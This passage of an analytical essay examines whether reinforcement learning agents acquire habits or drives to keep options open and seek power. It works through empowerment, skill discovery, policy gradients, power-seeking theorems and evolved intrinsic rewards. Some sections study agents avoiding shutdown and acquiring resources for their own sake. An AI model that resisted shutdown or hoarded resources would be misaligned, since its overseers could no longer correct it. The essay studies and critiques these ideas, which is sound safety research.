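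A lower bound of this kind does not guarantee that the state with more empowerment is the better place to start. Ji and colleagues give a counterexample with two reliable outcomes on one side and three less reliable outcomes on the other. The numbers are easy to work out for a similar case. Suppose one hall has two doors that always lead to the right room. Another has three doors, each of which leads to its own room 85% of the time and to each of the other two 7.5% of the time. With rewards again between 0 and 1, the results are:

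| | Two reliable doors | Three unreliable doors |
|---|---|---|
| One-step empowerment | 1 bit | 0.83 bits |
| Expected reward after learning the rewards | 0.667 | 0.694 |

An empowerment reward favours the first hall and task reward favours the second, even though the distribution is symmetric across rooms. Unreliable doors reduce empowerment a lot because they make it harder to infer the agent's choice from the outcome. They reduce expected task reward less because the agent still gets some reward when it ends up in its second-best room.

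The disagreement can be much larger if the distribution is uneven. Ji and colleagues prove that a state can have arbitrarily high empowerment while bringing almost no benefit once the agent learns its reward. If there are 1,024 rooms on the right and every reward is in L, the hall provides 10 bits of empowerment but no reward. They prove a similar result for continuous environments with smooth rewards. For example, if reward changes only gradually with the angle of a robot's joint, being able to reach a million distinguishable angles provides 20 bits of empowerment but almost no benefit.

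### Skill discovery as preparation for the worst task

POWER and potential empowerment rate individual states, while skill discovery produces a set of behaviours. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proves that this set is, in one particular sense, the best possible preparation for an unknown task.

Before the agent knows its task, it visits states according to some distribution ρ. An opponent then picks whichever reward function r is worst for that starting point. The agent responds by moving to a new distribution, ρ*, which it chooses to minimise the sum of two costs. One is regret, the reward that ρ* misses compared with the best policy for r. The other is the KL divergence between ρ* and ρ, which stands for the effort of adapting. The theorem states that

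min over ρ of max over r of [ regret + D_KL(ρ* ‖ ρ) ] = max I(s; z)

where I(s; z) is the mutual information between skills and the states they visit, which skill discovery maximises. The best starting distribution is the average of the skills.

At the fork, skill discovery learns one skill for each room. Averaged over these skills, the agent spends 20% of its time in each room, ignoring travel time. Whichever room the opponent picks, the agent starts log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits away from always going there. Any other starting distribution puts less than 20% in some room, and the opponent would pick that one. If the agent began with only 5% in L, the opponent could pick L, and the agent would start log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits away.

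The theorem therefore supports a policy that has practised reaching every room, L included, and gives no reason to prefer states with many options.

It also concerns the worst case, whereas training on a task distribution raises average performance. If L is the rewarded room in 60% of episodes and the agent always adapts fully, the starting distribution with the lowest average cost puts 60% in L and 10% in each of the other rooms. Its average cost is 1.8 bits, compared with 2.3 for the even distribution. Eysenbach and colleagues draw the same contrast with meta-learning, in which designers train an agent on many tasks to adapt quickly to new ones and typically judge it by its average performance.

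Eysenbach and colleagues call their model of adaptation somewhat unrealistic because the agent moves directly from one distribution over states to another, as though it already knew how every change to its policy would affect which states it visits. A real agent changes the parameters of a neural network and has to explore to discover the effects.

They also prove that the skills do not cover every optimal policy. Each skill is optimal for some reward function, but under a mild technical condition there can be no more distinct skills than states. The number of policies that could be optimal can be as large as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are at most 10 skills for up to 1,048,576 policies. The skills leave out some optimal policies because maximising mutual information gives zero probability to any policy that is closer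 to the average than the furthest ones are, even if it is useful for some task. An agent that only picks its best skill will often do worse than one trained on the task itself.

### Rewards spread evenly over states

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, connect effective empowerment to average reward. They consider a robot that helps a person without knowing what the person wants, by making the person's actions have more influence on what happens later. Their theorem gives a condition under which this also helps the person get more reward:

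√E ≤ (k / e) · J

E is the person's effective empowerment, discounted and summed over time. J is the person's expected return, averaged over all the reward functions the person might have. The constant e is about 2.72, and k describes how consistently the person picks better actions over worse ones. If k equals e and E is 0.25, J is at least 0.5.

The theorem assumes that the person can reach every state, that γ is close to 1, and that reward functions are spread uniformly, so no state is more likely than another to be valuable. It also assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning they choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of k times its expected return. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) restates the result for a single agent under the same assumptions, as motivation for measuring empowerment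 in language models.

The proof first shows that, over a long enough horizon, the person's actions now and the states they visit much later are related only because both depend on what the person wants. The actions therefore can't carry more information about those states than about the person's reward function. The second step assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational, so they choose almost at random when all the actions are about equally good. If their actions reveal a lot about what they want, some actions must therefore lead to substantially more reward than others.

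This makes the theorem a poor guide to whether an agent should enter the hall. The first step of the proof requires the distant future to depend on where the person is now only through what the person wants. But someone who enters L at the fork is still there a thousand steps later. The proof therefore doesn't cover decisions that permanently remove options, and those decisions matter most for option-keeping. Where the theorem applies, it relates a whole policy's empowerment to its average reward but doesn't rank individual states.

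The inequality also guarantees only that an agent with high effective empowerment earns some reward. An agent that always collects the reward in R3 earns everything available, yet its effective empowerment in the hall is 0 bits. To argue that training on task reward produces empowerment, we would need an inequality guaranteeing that an agent with high reward has some empowerment.

Myers and colleagues acknowledge that their argument relies on the uniform assumption. For other distributions, they say, it needs a correction that favours the states more likely to be valuable. At the fork, this correction would favour L if L gave the reward in 60% of episodes. They also warn that more empowerment can conflict with what someone wants. For example, having a child leaves a couple with fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having one.

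### Does universal AI maximise empowerment?

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, by Hayashi and Takahashi, goes further than the other arguments by claiming that an ideal reward-maximising agent also maximises empowerment. That agent is AIXI, a theoretical design that gives every computable environment a weight, updates the weights as it makes observations, and takes the action with the highest expected return. AIXI would need unlimited computing power. Self-AIXI, a more practical version, replaces much of the planning with predictions of its own future actions.

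Variational empowerment is the estimate that a program obtains when it trains a model to infer the agent's actions from their outcomes, much like the classifier that Ji and colleagues used in Crafter. Hayashi and Takahashi split it into two terms:

variational empowerment = I − D_KL(π* ‖ ζ)

Here, I is the mutual information between actions and what follows them, π* is the optimal policy, and ζ is Self-AIXI's current prediction of its own actions. The full formula averages the KL term over histories and sums it over several steps. As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π* and the KL term falls to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi treat this as equivalent to maximising variational empowerment, and conclude that AIXI, which Self-AIXI comes to resemble, also maximises empowerment.

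The conclusion doesn't follow, because the KL term is only the gap between an estimate and the quantity it estimates. Suppose an agent in the hall picks a door at random, and a half-trained classifier, given where the agent ends up, assigns the correct door a probability of 0.7. The estimated empowerment is log₂(0.7 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 1.5 bits. More training closes the gap and raises the estimate to 2 bits, but the agent is still in the hall, where its empowerment was 2 bits all along. In L, a fully trained classifier also has a gap of zero, and its estimate is 0 bits. A gap of zero therefore shows that the bound is tight, but not that the agent is in a state with high empowerment or will look for one.

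The argument holds only if the other term, I, rises as the agent gets better at earning reward. Whether it does depends on how I is defined. If I is the maximum over all possible ways of choosing actions, it is a fixed property of the agent's situation, and better predictions of the agent's own behaviour do not change it.

If *I* is the information under the agent's own policy, learning can reduce it. Belikov writes this quantity as H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s), the uncertainty about the action beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains once the outcome is known, so it can't exceed H(A | s). An untrained agent that picks doors in the hall at random has 2 bits of effective empowerment. Once it has learned that R3 always gives the reward, it picks the same door every time, so both entropies are zero and its effective empowerment is too. The KL term is also zero, because the agent now predicts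 its own actions perfectly.

The way the formula uses the two policies is also a problem. In variational empowerment, the classifier estimates the probability of an action given the outcome that followed. Hayashi and Takahashi replace this with the probabilities that π* and ζ assign to an action before it is taken, but the two are different in general. At the fork, for example, once we see the agent in L, the probability that it went left is 1, however rarely its policy goes left.

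Hayashi and Takahashi also claim separately that an agent can seek power for its own sake as well as for the reward it brings. Their example is the tie that may leave a purely reward-driven agent indifferent. They say an agent seeking empowerment would prefer the region with more control. But in this example the preference comes from the empowerment term, since the reward-driven agent would share it if maximising reward were enough to produce it.

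AIXI has good reason to keep its options open in many situations. It starts out uncertain about its environment and learns as it goes, so it is often like the agent that finds out which room holds the reward after the first door. If the rooms were equally likely to hold it, AIXI would go right at the fork. This instrumental option-keeping follows from maximising expected reward, without an added reward for empowerment.

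## How does selecting a policy differ from designing a reward?

The comparison so far has been between best policies, but a trained agent reaches its policy through many small changes, which can leave it with tendencies that its reward doesn't call for. Selection is any process that keeps whatever raised a score, without specifying how to raise it. It can act on the reward, as in an evolutionary search over rewards, but in ordinary training it acts on the policy.

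An engineered empowerment bonus rewards the agent for having options at every step, whatever the task. Task reward reinforces keeping options open only if the agent tries it, it raises the return, and the learning algorithm credits that return to the choice that kept them open.

### The push towards the hall

Many reinforcement learning algorithms are policy-gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the average return. In the basic version, as Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains, training reinforces each action in proportion to Gₜ, the return from that action onwards. The average change to the parameters is proportional to

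∇J = E[ Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ, g) ]

where J is the average return and ∇ log π is the change in the parameters that makes the chosen action more likely.

The agent that learns its target before it reaches the fork goes right with probability σ(b + w_g), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The policy uses b for every task and w_g only when the target is room g. All parameters start at zero, so at first the agent goes each way half the time. Each of the five rooms is equally likely to be the target, γ is 1, and we assume for now that the agent always picks the correct door once it is in the hall.

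A rewarded trip to the right pushes b up by 0.5, a rewarded trip to the left pushes it down by 0.5, and a trip without reward has no effect. Rewarded trips to the right make up 40% of episodes and rewarded trips to the left make up 10%, so the average push is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. More generally, if p is the probability of going right in every task, the push is

p(1 − p) × (average return from going right − average return from going left)

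which here is 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.15.

The agent knows its target in every episode, so the best policy has no preference for the hall as such. The shared parameter moves to the right anyway, because four of the five targets are there. Each w_g moves only a third as fast, since it learns from a fifth of the episodes. If we follow the average pushes with a learning rate of 0.1, training goes roughly like this:

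| Updates | Goes right when the target is on the right | Goes right when the target is L | Push on b | Goes right if only b matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.15 | 50% |
| 150 | 88% | 67% | 0.04 | 81% |
| 400 | 93% | 47% | about 0 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 12% | about 0 | 87% |

At first the agent gets worse at finding L. After 150 updates it goes right two-thirds of the time, even when it has information that L has the reward. Further training removes most of this error as the policy learns to use that information, but an experimenter who tested the agent at 150 updates might conclude that it had a drive to keep its options open.

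The last column shows how the agent behaves when given an unfamiliar task description, for which w_g is still zero. The push on b fades, but nothing reverses the change it has already made to b. If both doors give the same reward for this new task, the agent still goes right 87% of the time, and more training on the task gives it no reason to change. This fits the definition of an option-keeping habit. When L is rewarded and the agent has learned the description, it mostly goes left, so it mostly abandons the habit when keeping it would reduce its reward.

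This makes a habit possible, but the example depends heavily on the shared parameter, b. A lookup table with a separate entry for each task would have no b, so it would still choose each room 50% of the time when given an unfamiliar description. The habit also depends on where the targets are, rather than on which room offers options. If L gave the reward in 60% of episodes, the initial push would be 0.25 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.05, towards L, the room with no options.

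The parameter b also only means "go right". If the hall is on the left in half the episodes and on the right in the other half, the updates to b cancel, and a tendency to choose the hall can develop only in a parameter tied to a feature that indicates which side the hall is on. That feature could be the number of rooms behind each door, or just as easily the colour of the hall's door if that colour never varies. The agent would learn a general habit of keeping its options open only if its network had a feature that tracked options across many environments and training tied the tendency to that feature.

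### When the push is missing

Each of the three conditions can fail at the fork. An agent that goes right only 1% of the time gets a push of about 0.006, 1/25 of the original, because it rarely tries the hall, and an agent that never goes right gets no push.

The return may also not rise. If the agent picks a door in the hall at random, it finds a target on the right only a quarter of the time. The average return from going right is then 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, the same as from going left, so the push is zero. The hall therefore has no advantage early in training, and the push appears only as the agent learns to use the options it has.

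How much credit an action gets depends on how soon the reward follows. If going through the hall took 20 steps to lead to reward and γ were 0.9, the average return from going right would be 0.8 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.1. That is less than the 0.2 from going left, so training would make the agent less likely to enter the hall.

An empowerment bonus works without most of these conditions. With a weight of 0.1 per bit, entering the hall earns 0.2 immediately in every task. The bonus adds 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 to the initial push even when the agent's choices in the hall are random. It also favours the hall when task reward is equal either way. The agent still has to try the hall, but the designers have guaranteed that doing so raises the return.

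### Do networks learn what tasks share first?

Real networks have no parameter labelled "shared", so it matters whether they form an equivalent. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Make Haste Slowly*, using networks built from rectified linear units, a standard component that outputs zero for negative inputs. Each network was given an object and a context and had to list the object's properties. Some properties were the same in every context, and others applied in only one.

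An equivalent network made of simpler pathways gives the exact course of learning. One pathway was active in all contexts and learned the average pattern. The other pathways then learned what was left over. With three contexts, each of the others was active in two, and no neuron was specific to a single context. Sharing increased with the number of contexts, up to five, the most tested. In a version with two hidden layers, the common pathway took shape around the 500th pass through the data and the others only around the 12,000th.

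This resembles the fork, where b changes first and the task-specific parameters later correct it without erasing it. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) explains why. When several pathways could solve the same problem, those that share the most structure learn fastest and dominate the solution. This depends on the initial weights. Networks that began with small weights formed shared representations and could handle combinations absent from training, while those in a regime where internal features hardly change did neither.

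Both results come from supervised learning, in which the network receives the correct answer for every example. In reinforcement learning, the agent's choices determine which examples it sees, and it might never find the reward that would correct an early tendency. The results make it plausible that task-trained agents share a tendency, but neither is about keeping options open.

### What training reinforces and what the agent wants

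*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training on task reward need not produce an agent that wants task reward. When an agent gets a reward for putting away rubbish, the update strengthens the computations that led it to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The update strengthens thoughts about the reward itself only if they were already present and helped to produce the behaviour. An agent that did want task reward would go left whenever L had the higher expected reward, so a drive could not affect its choice.

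Training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't guarantee an agent that pursues reward. Evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes, yet it did not produce organisms that care only about doing so. Turner adds that selection for reward is equally strong selection for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

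This helps the case for a habit or drive because it allows for values other than reward. But it also shows why there is no special reason to expect option-keeping to be one of them. At the fork with five targets, going to the room named in the description always brings reward, while going right does so for only four of the five targets. Selection therefore favors following the description more strongly. It would favor going right equally only if going to L were never rewarded, so that every successful episode passed through the hall.

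Turner also considers a broad curriculum. If an agent is trained to solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks might reinforce reward-focused thinking, while each task's own skills would be reinforced only by that task. The same could apply to thinking about options. Redwood Research similarly suggests that widely applicable patterns have an advantage because training reinforces them in more circumstances. Turner replies that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

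In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The clearest example is an algorithm that plans explicitly for reward, since it chooses a door based on the reward it predicts. The case for an acquired habit is therefore weaker for a planner than for the policy at the fork, though errors in the planner's predictions could still produce something similar.

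*Two notions of a goal* points out that an agent with a training cut-off keeps choosing actions after deployment but stops learning from feedback. If the agent at the fork stopped training after 150 updates, its tendency to go right when L is rewarded would be permanent.

### Power for its own sake

Money, computing power and access to other systems help with many tasks, so training may reinforce the computations that acquire them across tasks that otherwise have little in common. An agent might then come to seek power for its own sake. For example, it might reserve a spare server for every job, even when the extra server can't help. This would require only a strong enough tendency carried over from training, not a secret plan or a distant goal.

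A component that simply acquires resources may not differ from ordinary instrumental behaviour. Tasks go wrong in unpredictable ways, so an agent that faces many kinds of task may do well to keep a reserve even without a known use for it. Every agent also has to stop deliberating at some point and act. A driver who checks the mirror automatically isn't thinking about collisions, but the habit still helps avoid them. On this view, the resource-acquiring component is how the agent carries out an instrumental strategy.

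As the objection says, we can't identify a drive just by finding such a component, but the two accounts can still imply different behaviour. Suppose a job is worth 20 and a spare server costs 1. If the main server has a 10% chance of failing, which would ruin the job, the spare saves 2 on average, so the agent should buy it, as it should whenever the chance of failure is above 5%. Now suppose the agent knows that the main server can't fail. An agent with a habit might take a free spare, but only an agent with a drive would keep paying 1 for it.

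The agent has to know that failure is impossible, or caution would explain the purchase just as well. In a middle case, the agent buys at a 4% chance of failure and loses 0.2 on average. That purchase might reflect a weak drive or a poor estimate of the risk. Repeated tests at 0% would help distinguish these explanations.

Training works against a drive wherever gaining options means giving up reward. At the fork, the agent learns to go left from episodes in which L gives reward. If L never gave reward, the initial push on b would be 0.25, every w_g would move in the same direction, and the agent would have no reason to learn when to avoid the hall. In a discussion of agents that seek reward only as a means to a long-term goal, Redwood Research suggests that reasoning may atrophy if training never uses it. A check on whether options are worth what the agent gives up for them could atrophy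 in a similar way. An agent trained without reward at L might go right even when L later gives reward, though more training with L as a target would probably correct this. The argument for a drive is therefore strongest for tasks in which gathering resources nearly always helps and rarely requires giving anything up.

### Counting arguments about trained agents

Turner and colleagues' theorem applies only to optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) removed that restriction in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter and produces a decision. For example, the procedure could be a whole training run and the parameter could be its reward function.

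The theorem's condition is called retargetability. A procedure is retargetable n times from outcome set A to outcome set B if every parameter setting that makes it choose A over B has n rearrangements that make it choose B instead, with no rearranged setting counted twice. By the theorem, among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A.

A version of *Pac-Man* with three outcomes illustrates this: death by a ghost, a cherry or an apple. If an agent values them at 10, 5 and 0, death is best. But there are six ways to assign those values, and survival is best in four of them. At the fork, we can swap L's reward with that of any of the four rooms on the right, so n is 4.

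Very simple procedures can meet the condition. One of the paper's examples is a dial with six settings, where setting 1 leads to death and the other five to survival. Another is a procedure that picks an outcome at random. Both tend to choose survival in the theorem's sense, though neither has anything like a motive.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the role of exploration with an agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* that is rewarded for the items it holds at the end, such as keys and swords. A weak training algorithm that never gets out of the first room can't be retargeted to train an agent that leaves, because rewards elsewhere never affect what it learns. A better algorithm can reach a sword a few rooms away. If that algorithm trains an agent that stays in the first room with a key, swapping the rewards for keys and swords makes it train one that leaves. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect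 more capable training methods to be more retargetable. They also speculate that capable agents may develop internal goals that depend on the reward function, in which case most reward functions would train agents that seek power.

The theorem applies directly to an agent that reads its task, because we can treat the task as the parameter. But going right for four targets out of five is instrumental option-keeping, and that count doesn't show which door the agent would choose in a tie or what it would give up to go right.

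*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) deals more directly with how one trained agent behaves in a new situation. It defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fits both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When experimenters moved the coin, an agent trained this way ignored it.

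They then place the agent in a new state where one action shuts it down and the others lead to states it has never visited. Rewards in unvisited states had no effect on training, so swapping them produces another goal in the set. Suppose the agent would shut down under one goal. Swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent can reach and keep returning to gives a goal under which it stays on, provided it gives enough weight to future rewards. With n such states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, which is 80% for four states and 99% for ninety-nine.

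Krakovna and Kramar turn this proportion into a probability by assuming that training picks a goal from the set uniformly at random. They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent cannot reach any training state from the new state. They list these assumptions as simplifications and call for work on how likely each is to hold.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) disputes the assumption that the choice is random. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake could steal it, kill it, use it to frighten children or walk away. Most people walk away, and listing more bad options hardly changes the chance that they will. They have never faced this exact choice, but they have learned about theft and cruelty. Thorstad argues that modern AI systems also learn general features, so a model that would not steal a garden snake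 is unlikely to steal an albino one. In the same way, an agent could have learned enough about shutdown requests to honour one in a new setting.

Thorstad's objection is a serious problem for the 80% and 99% figures, which come entirely from treating unfamiliar states as blank. But if agents carry general features into new situations, a habit of preferring places with many options could still be one of them. To find out, we would need to know what the agent learned, and we can't determine that by counting the available goals.

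Even if a random draw were realistic, the agent would be avoiding shutdown for the sake of its learned goal. It might refuse a large task reward in L because it wanted something behind the hall, which would look like a drive to keep its options open. One way to tell the two motives apart is to close three of the hall's four doors. An agent that wants what is behind the open door would still go right, but one that wants options would no longer have a reason to.

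### What engineered rewards add

In the earlier work on power-seeking, Thorstad gives another objection that shows the difference between the two kinds of reward. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. Each state might be a different way of counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the counting theorem implies that going there tends to be optimal, so designers could keep agents out of trouble by offering them Dreamland. If this seems absurd because the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what an agent would do.

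The number of states in a place can determine whether an agent with an engineered reward goes there. Suppose Dreamland has 1,024 states that the agent can choose between in one step, and the designers treat each as a separate outcome. Entering Dreamland then provides 10 bits of empowerment, compared with 2 for the hall, so an agent rewarded only for empowerment should go there. An agent trained on the five original targets has no such reason to go, because its training never included a target in Dreamland and its reward doesn't depend on the number of states there.

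In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe that reward functions often mix people's final goals with their beliefs about how to achieve them. An empowerment bonus mixes the two by design, because it directly rewards something that is useful for many tasks. An agent that pursues empowerment is then doing what its reward specifies. With task reward alone, any conversion of a means into an end has to happen inside the agent, so we can't learn whether it happens by studying the behaviour of agents trained with a bonus.

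A general habit requires a feature that tracks options in many environments. Engineered rewards do help with this earlier step, because the empowerment experiments show that networks can learn to estimate options. Mohamed and Rezende's networks did so from images. But those networks were trained explicitly to estimate empowerment. Under task reward, the nearest equivalent is a network that predicts the return before the agent knows its target. At the fork, it would rate L above the hall if L gave reward in 60% of episodes, so the feature would track expected reward more closely than options.

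A general measure of power cannot fill this gap either. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but proves that no measure of power can rank every set of options without information about what the agent ultimately wants. Predictions improve when an agent could gain near-absolute power. For agents with modest choices, like the one at the fork, the task distribution has to supply the missing information.

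Engineered rewards are least useful for understanding the step from habit to drive, because designers set how much task reward an agent will give up for options when they choose the size of the bonus. With task reward alone, that amount depends on how often having options meant getting less reward in training. In the five-target example, it falls towards zero as the agent learns to go left for L.

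## What happens when selection chooses the intrinsic reward?

Designers can train agents on many candidate intrinsic rewards and keep the one whose agents do best at the task, rather than choosing a reward themselves. They score the candidates only on task success, so if the rewards they keep are for exploring or gathering resources, task success alone can select for such motives. This method is the closest existing link between engineered rewards and drives that emerge from training.

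### A search outside and a learner inside

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) modelled the procedure on evolution. Monkeys will work at mechanical puzzles for hours with no reward except the puzzle. Singh and colleagues argue that evolution made such activities rewarding in themselves because they helped animals reproduce, just as it made eating rewarding.

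In their optimal reward framework, an inner learner spends a lifetime in one environment, learning from a reward function r. An outer search compares reward functions by the fitness the learner achieves with each:

r* = arg max over r in R of E[ F(h) ], with env ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), env⟩

A(r) is the learner when it uses reward r, P is the distribution of environments, and h is the history of one lifetime. F is the fitness of that history, which serves as the task reward. R is the set of reward functions being searched. The learner receives r but not F. It starts afresh in each environment, so only the reward function carries over from one lifetime to the next.

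R always includes a fitness-based reward, which depends only on the events that raise fitness, so the best reward in R cannot do worse than the fitness-based one on average. An experiment is needed to find out whether it does better and, if so, what it rewards.

### The boxes experiment

Singh and colleagues used a 6 × 6 grid divided by barriers into four areas. Two boxes sit in two of the four corners, in one of six possible placements, and stay there for the agent's whole lifetime. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent must eat during that step or the food escapes. The box is then open, with a 0.1 probability of closing at each step. Eating adds 1 to fitness and satiates the agent for one step. The agent is hungry at all other times.

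The inner learner used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return from each action in each state. The search covered 54,000 reward functions. Each assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of the agent's hunger and the boxes' state, and ignored the agent's location.

There were two conditions. In the constant condition, a lifetime lasted 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the step condition, it lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, so no agent could gain any fitness until step 10,000. The search found these rewards:

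| Agent and boxes | Constant: best | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
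| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the constant condition, the best reward gave a hungry agent 0.1 to 0.2 for a half-open box, although opening a box adds nothing to fitness. In the step condition, the reward for a half-open box was slightly negative, but 0.04 higher than for the other hungry states. Agents with this reward opened empty boxes throughout the first half of their lives and learned how to reach them. When food appeared, they could eat immediately, while agents with the fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening a box led to food.

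The best reward also made agents run back and forth between the boxes, while agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close. The designers had picked a closing probability that made running the better strategy. A box took ten steps on average to close, and walking to the other box usually took fewer.

Agents with some of the other rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time, but they ate less because they didn't stop to eat after opening a box. The search therefore didn't select those rewards.

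A motive for opening boxes differs from a motive for keeping options open, because opening a box without eating wastes a meal. The best reward in the constant condition gave a hungry agent −0.02 with two closed boxes, −0.05 with one and −0.01 with none, which shows no consistent preference for keeping food available. Some of these numbers may not reflect motives. The learner's table of action values starts close to zero, so a small penalty for hunger makes untried actions look better than familiar ones and causes the agent to explore.

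### A reward for water

An earlier experiment, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), comes closer to gathering resources. It uses the same grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating raises fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, so being free of thirst keeps the option of eating open. After a drink, the agent becomes thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

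The search covered 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. Every reward that did better than the best fitness-based one included some penalty for thirst, and fitness peaked when the penalty was 0.04. Some other rewards kept agents free of thirst far more of the time, but made this so rewarding that the agents didn't eat often enough.

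Because the search sets the weights, we can work out roughly what the agent would give up for water. If the food disappeared, a fully trained agent would still drink, because its reward is 0.04 lower on each step when it is thirsty. A drink lasts about ten steps, so it is worth about 0.4. A meal is worth at least 0.5, so the agent would not normally give up a meal for a drink. Selection on eating alone has produced something like a habit, in that the agent keeps drinking when this brings no food but not when it would mean missing food. The rewards that made agents drink too much produced something more like a drive, and the search rejected them because the excess drinking lowered fitness.

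Exhaustive searches like these work only when there are few candidates. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used genetic programming on the same problem, evolving small programs that calculate a reward. The evolved reward outperformed the one from the exhaustive search. Adding up to four irrelevant random variables to the programs' inputs slowed evolution only a little, apparently because the programs evolved to ignore them. Researchers still use such searches. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes an outer search for the reward that trains the policy that generalises best.

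### Rewards learned by gradient descent

In the boxes and water experiments, designers chose a few features, such as thirst, and the search could only set numbers for them. Zheng, Oh and colleagues relaxed this restriction in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020). Their reward function was a recurrent neural network, which has a memory, and it received the agent's entire history of states, actions and task rewards.

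Each lifetime began with a new task and a randomly initialised policy, which then learned only from the intrinsic reward. The outer process adjusted the reward's parameters, η, to raise the lifetime return, G, which is the task reward added up over all the episodes in a lifetime. The gradient is

∇_η J = E[ G · ∇_θ log π(a | s) · ∇_η θ ]

where θ stands for the policy's parameters. This is the ordinary policy gradient with one more factor, ∇_η θ, which measures how a change in the reward would have changed the policy. Following that effect through thousands of policy updates would be impractical, so they followed it through five at a time and trained a second network to predict the rest of the lifetime return.

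They tested the method in four settings, all grid worlds:

| Setting | Task | What the learned reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | Find an invisible goal, which stays put for 200 episodes | Visiting new places until the agent finds the goal, then going straight back to it |
| Random ABC | Choose an object; A is worth −1 to 1, B −0.5 to 0 and C 0 to 0.5, fixed for 50 episodes | Trying A and C, avoiding B, then repeating the better one |
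| Key-Box | As above, but the agent needs a key to open any of the three boxes | Fetching the key first |
| Non-stationary ABC | A and C are worth 1 and −1, and swap every 250 episodes | Committing less firmly to the better object just before a swap |

New agents learned faster in Empty Rooms with the learned reward than with task reward alone or task reward plus a coverage bonus. In Random ABC and Key-Box they explored almost as well as possible, while agents trained on task reward alone never learned to open a box in Key-Box. In the last setting they recovered more quickly from each swap. The learned reward had an advantage in these comparisons because only it carried over knowledge from many earlier lifetimes.

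Zheng and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without the lifetime history, the reward could not depend on what the agent had already tried, and the agent performed worse. Optimising the return over the lifetime instead of the episode also improved performance in three of the settings. Trying object A may lower the return in one episode, but the agent can use what it learns in all the later ones.

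This is the best evidence in this line of work that selection on task success can produce curiosity, but the curiosity was instrumental. In Empty Rooms, the learned reward stopped encouraging exploration once the agent had found the goal, because there was only one goal. The coverage bonus and another engineered curiosity reward kept encouraging exploration, which interfered with using the goal.

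The fork helps explain why. Suppose the reward stays in one of its five rooms for a lifetime of ten episodes, and the agent isn't told which. An agent that tries a new room each episode until it finds the reward, then keeps returning to that room, earns 8 on average. An agent that does the same but never goes left averages 6.8, because it earns nothing in lifetimes when the reward is in L. Selection on lifetime return would therefore favour a temporary interest in untried rooms, including L, over a lasting preference for the hall.

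Two of the settings are closer to option-keeping. The key in Key-Box has no value in itself but gives access to all three boxes, like a general-purpose resource. But the agent needed it in every lifetime, so the experiment can't show whether the reward for fetching it would persist if the key became useless or a disadvantage. In Non-stationary ABC, the learned reward made the agent's choices more random shortly before each swap, which kept it ready to change. But this flexibility followed the regular schedule of the swaps and appeared when it was about to be useful.

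### Compensating for a limited learner

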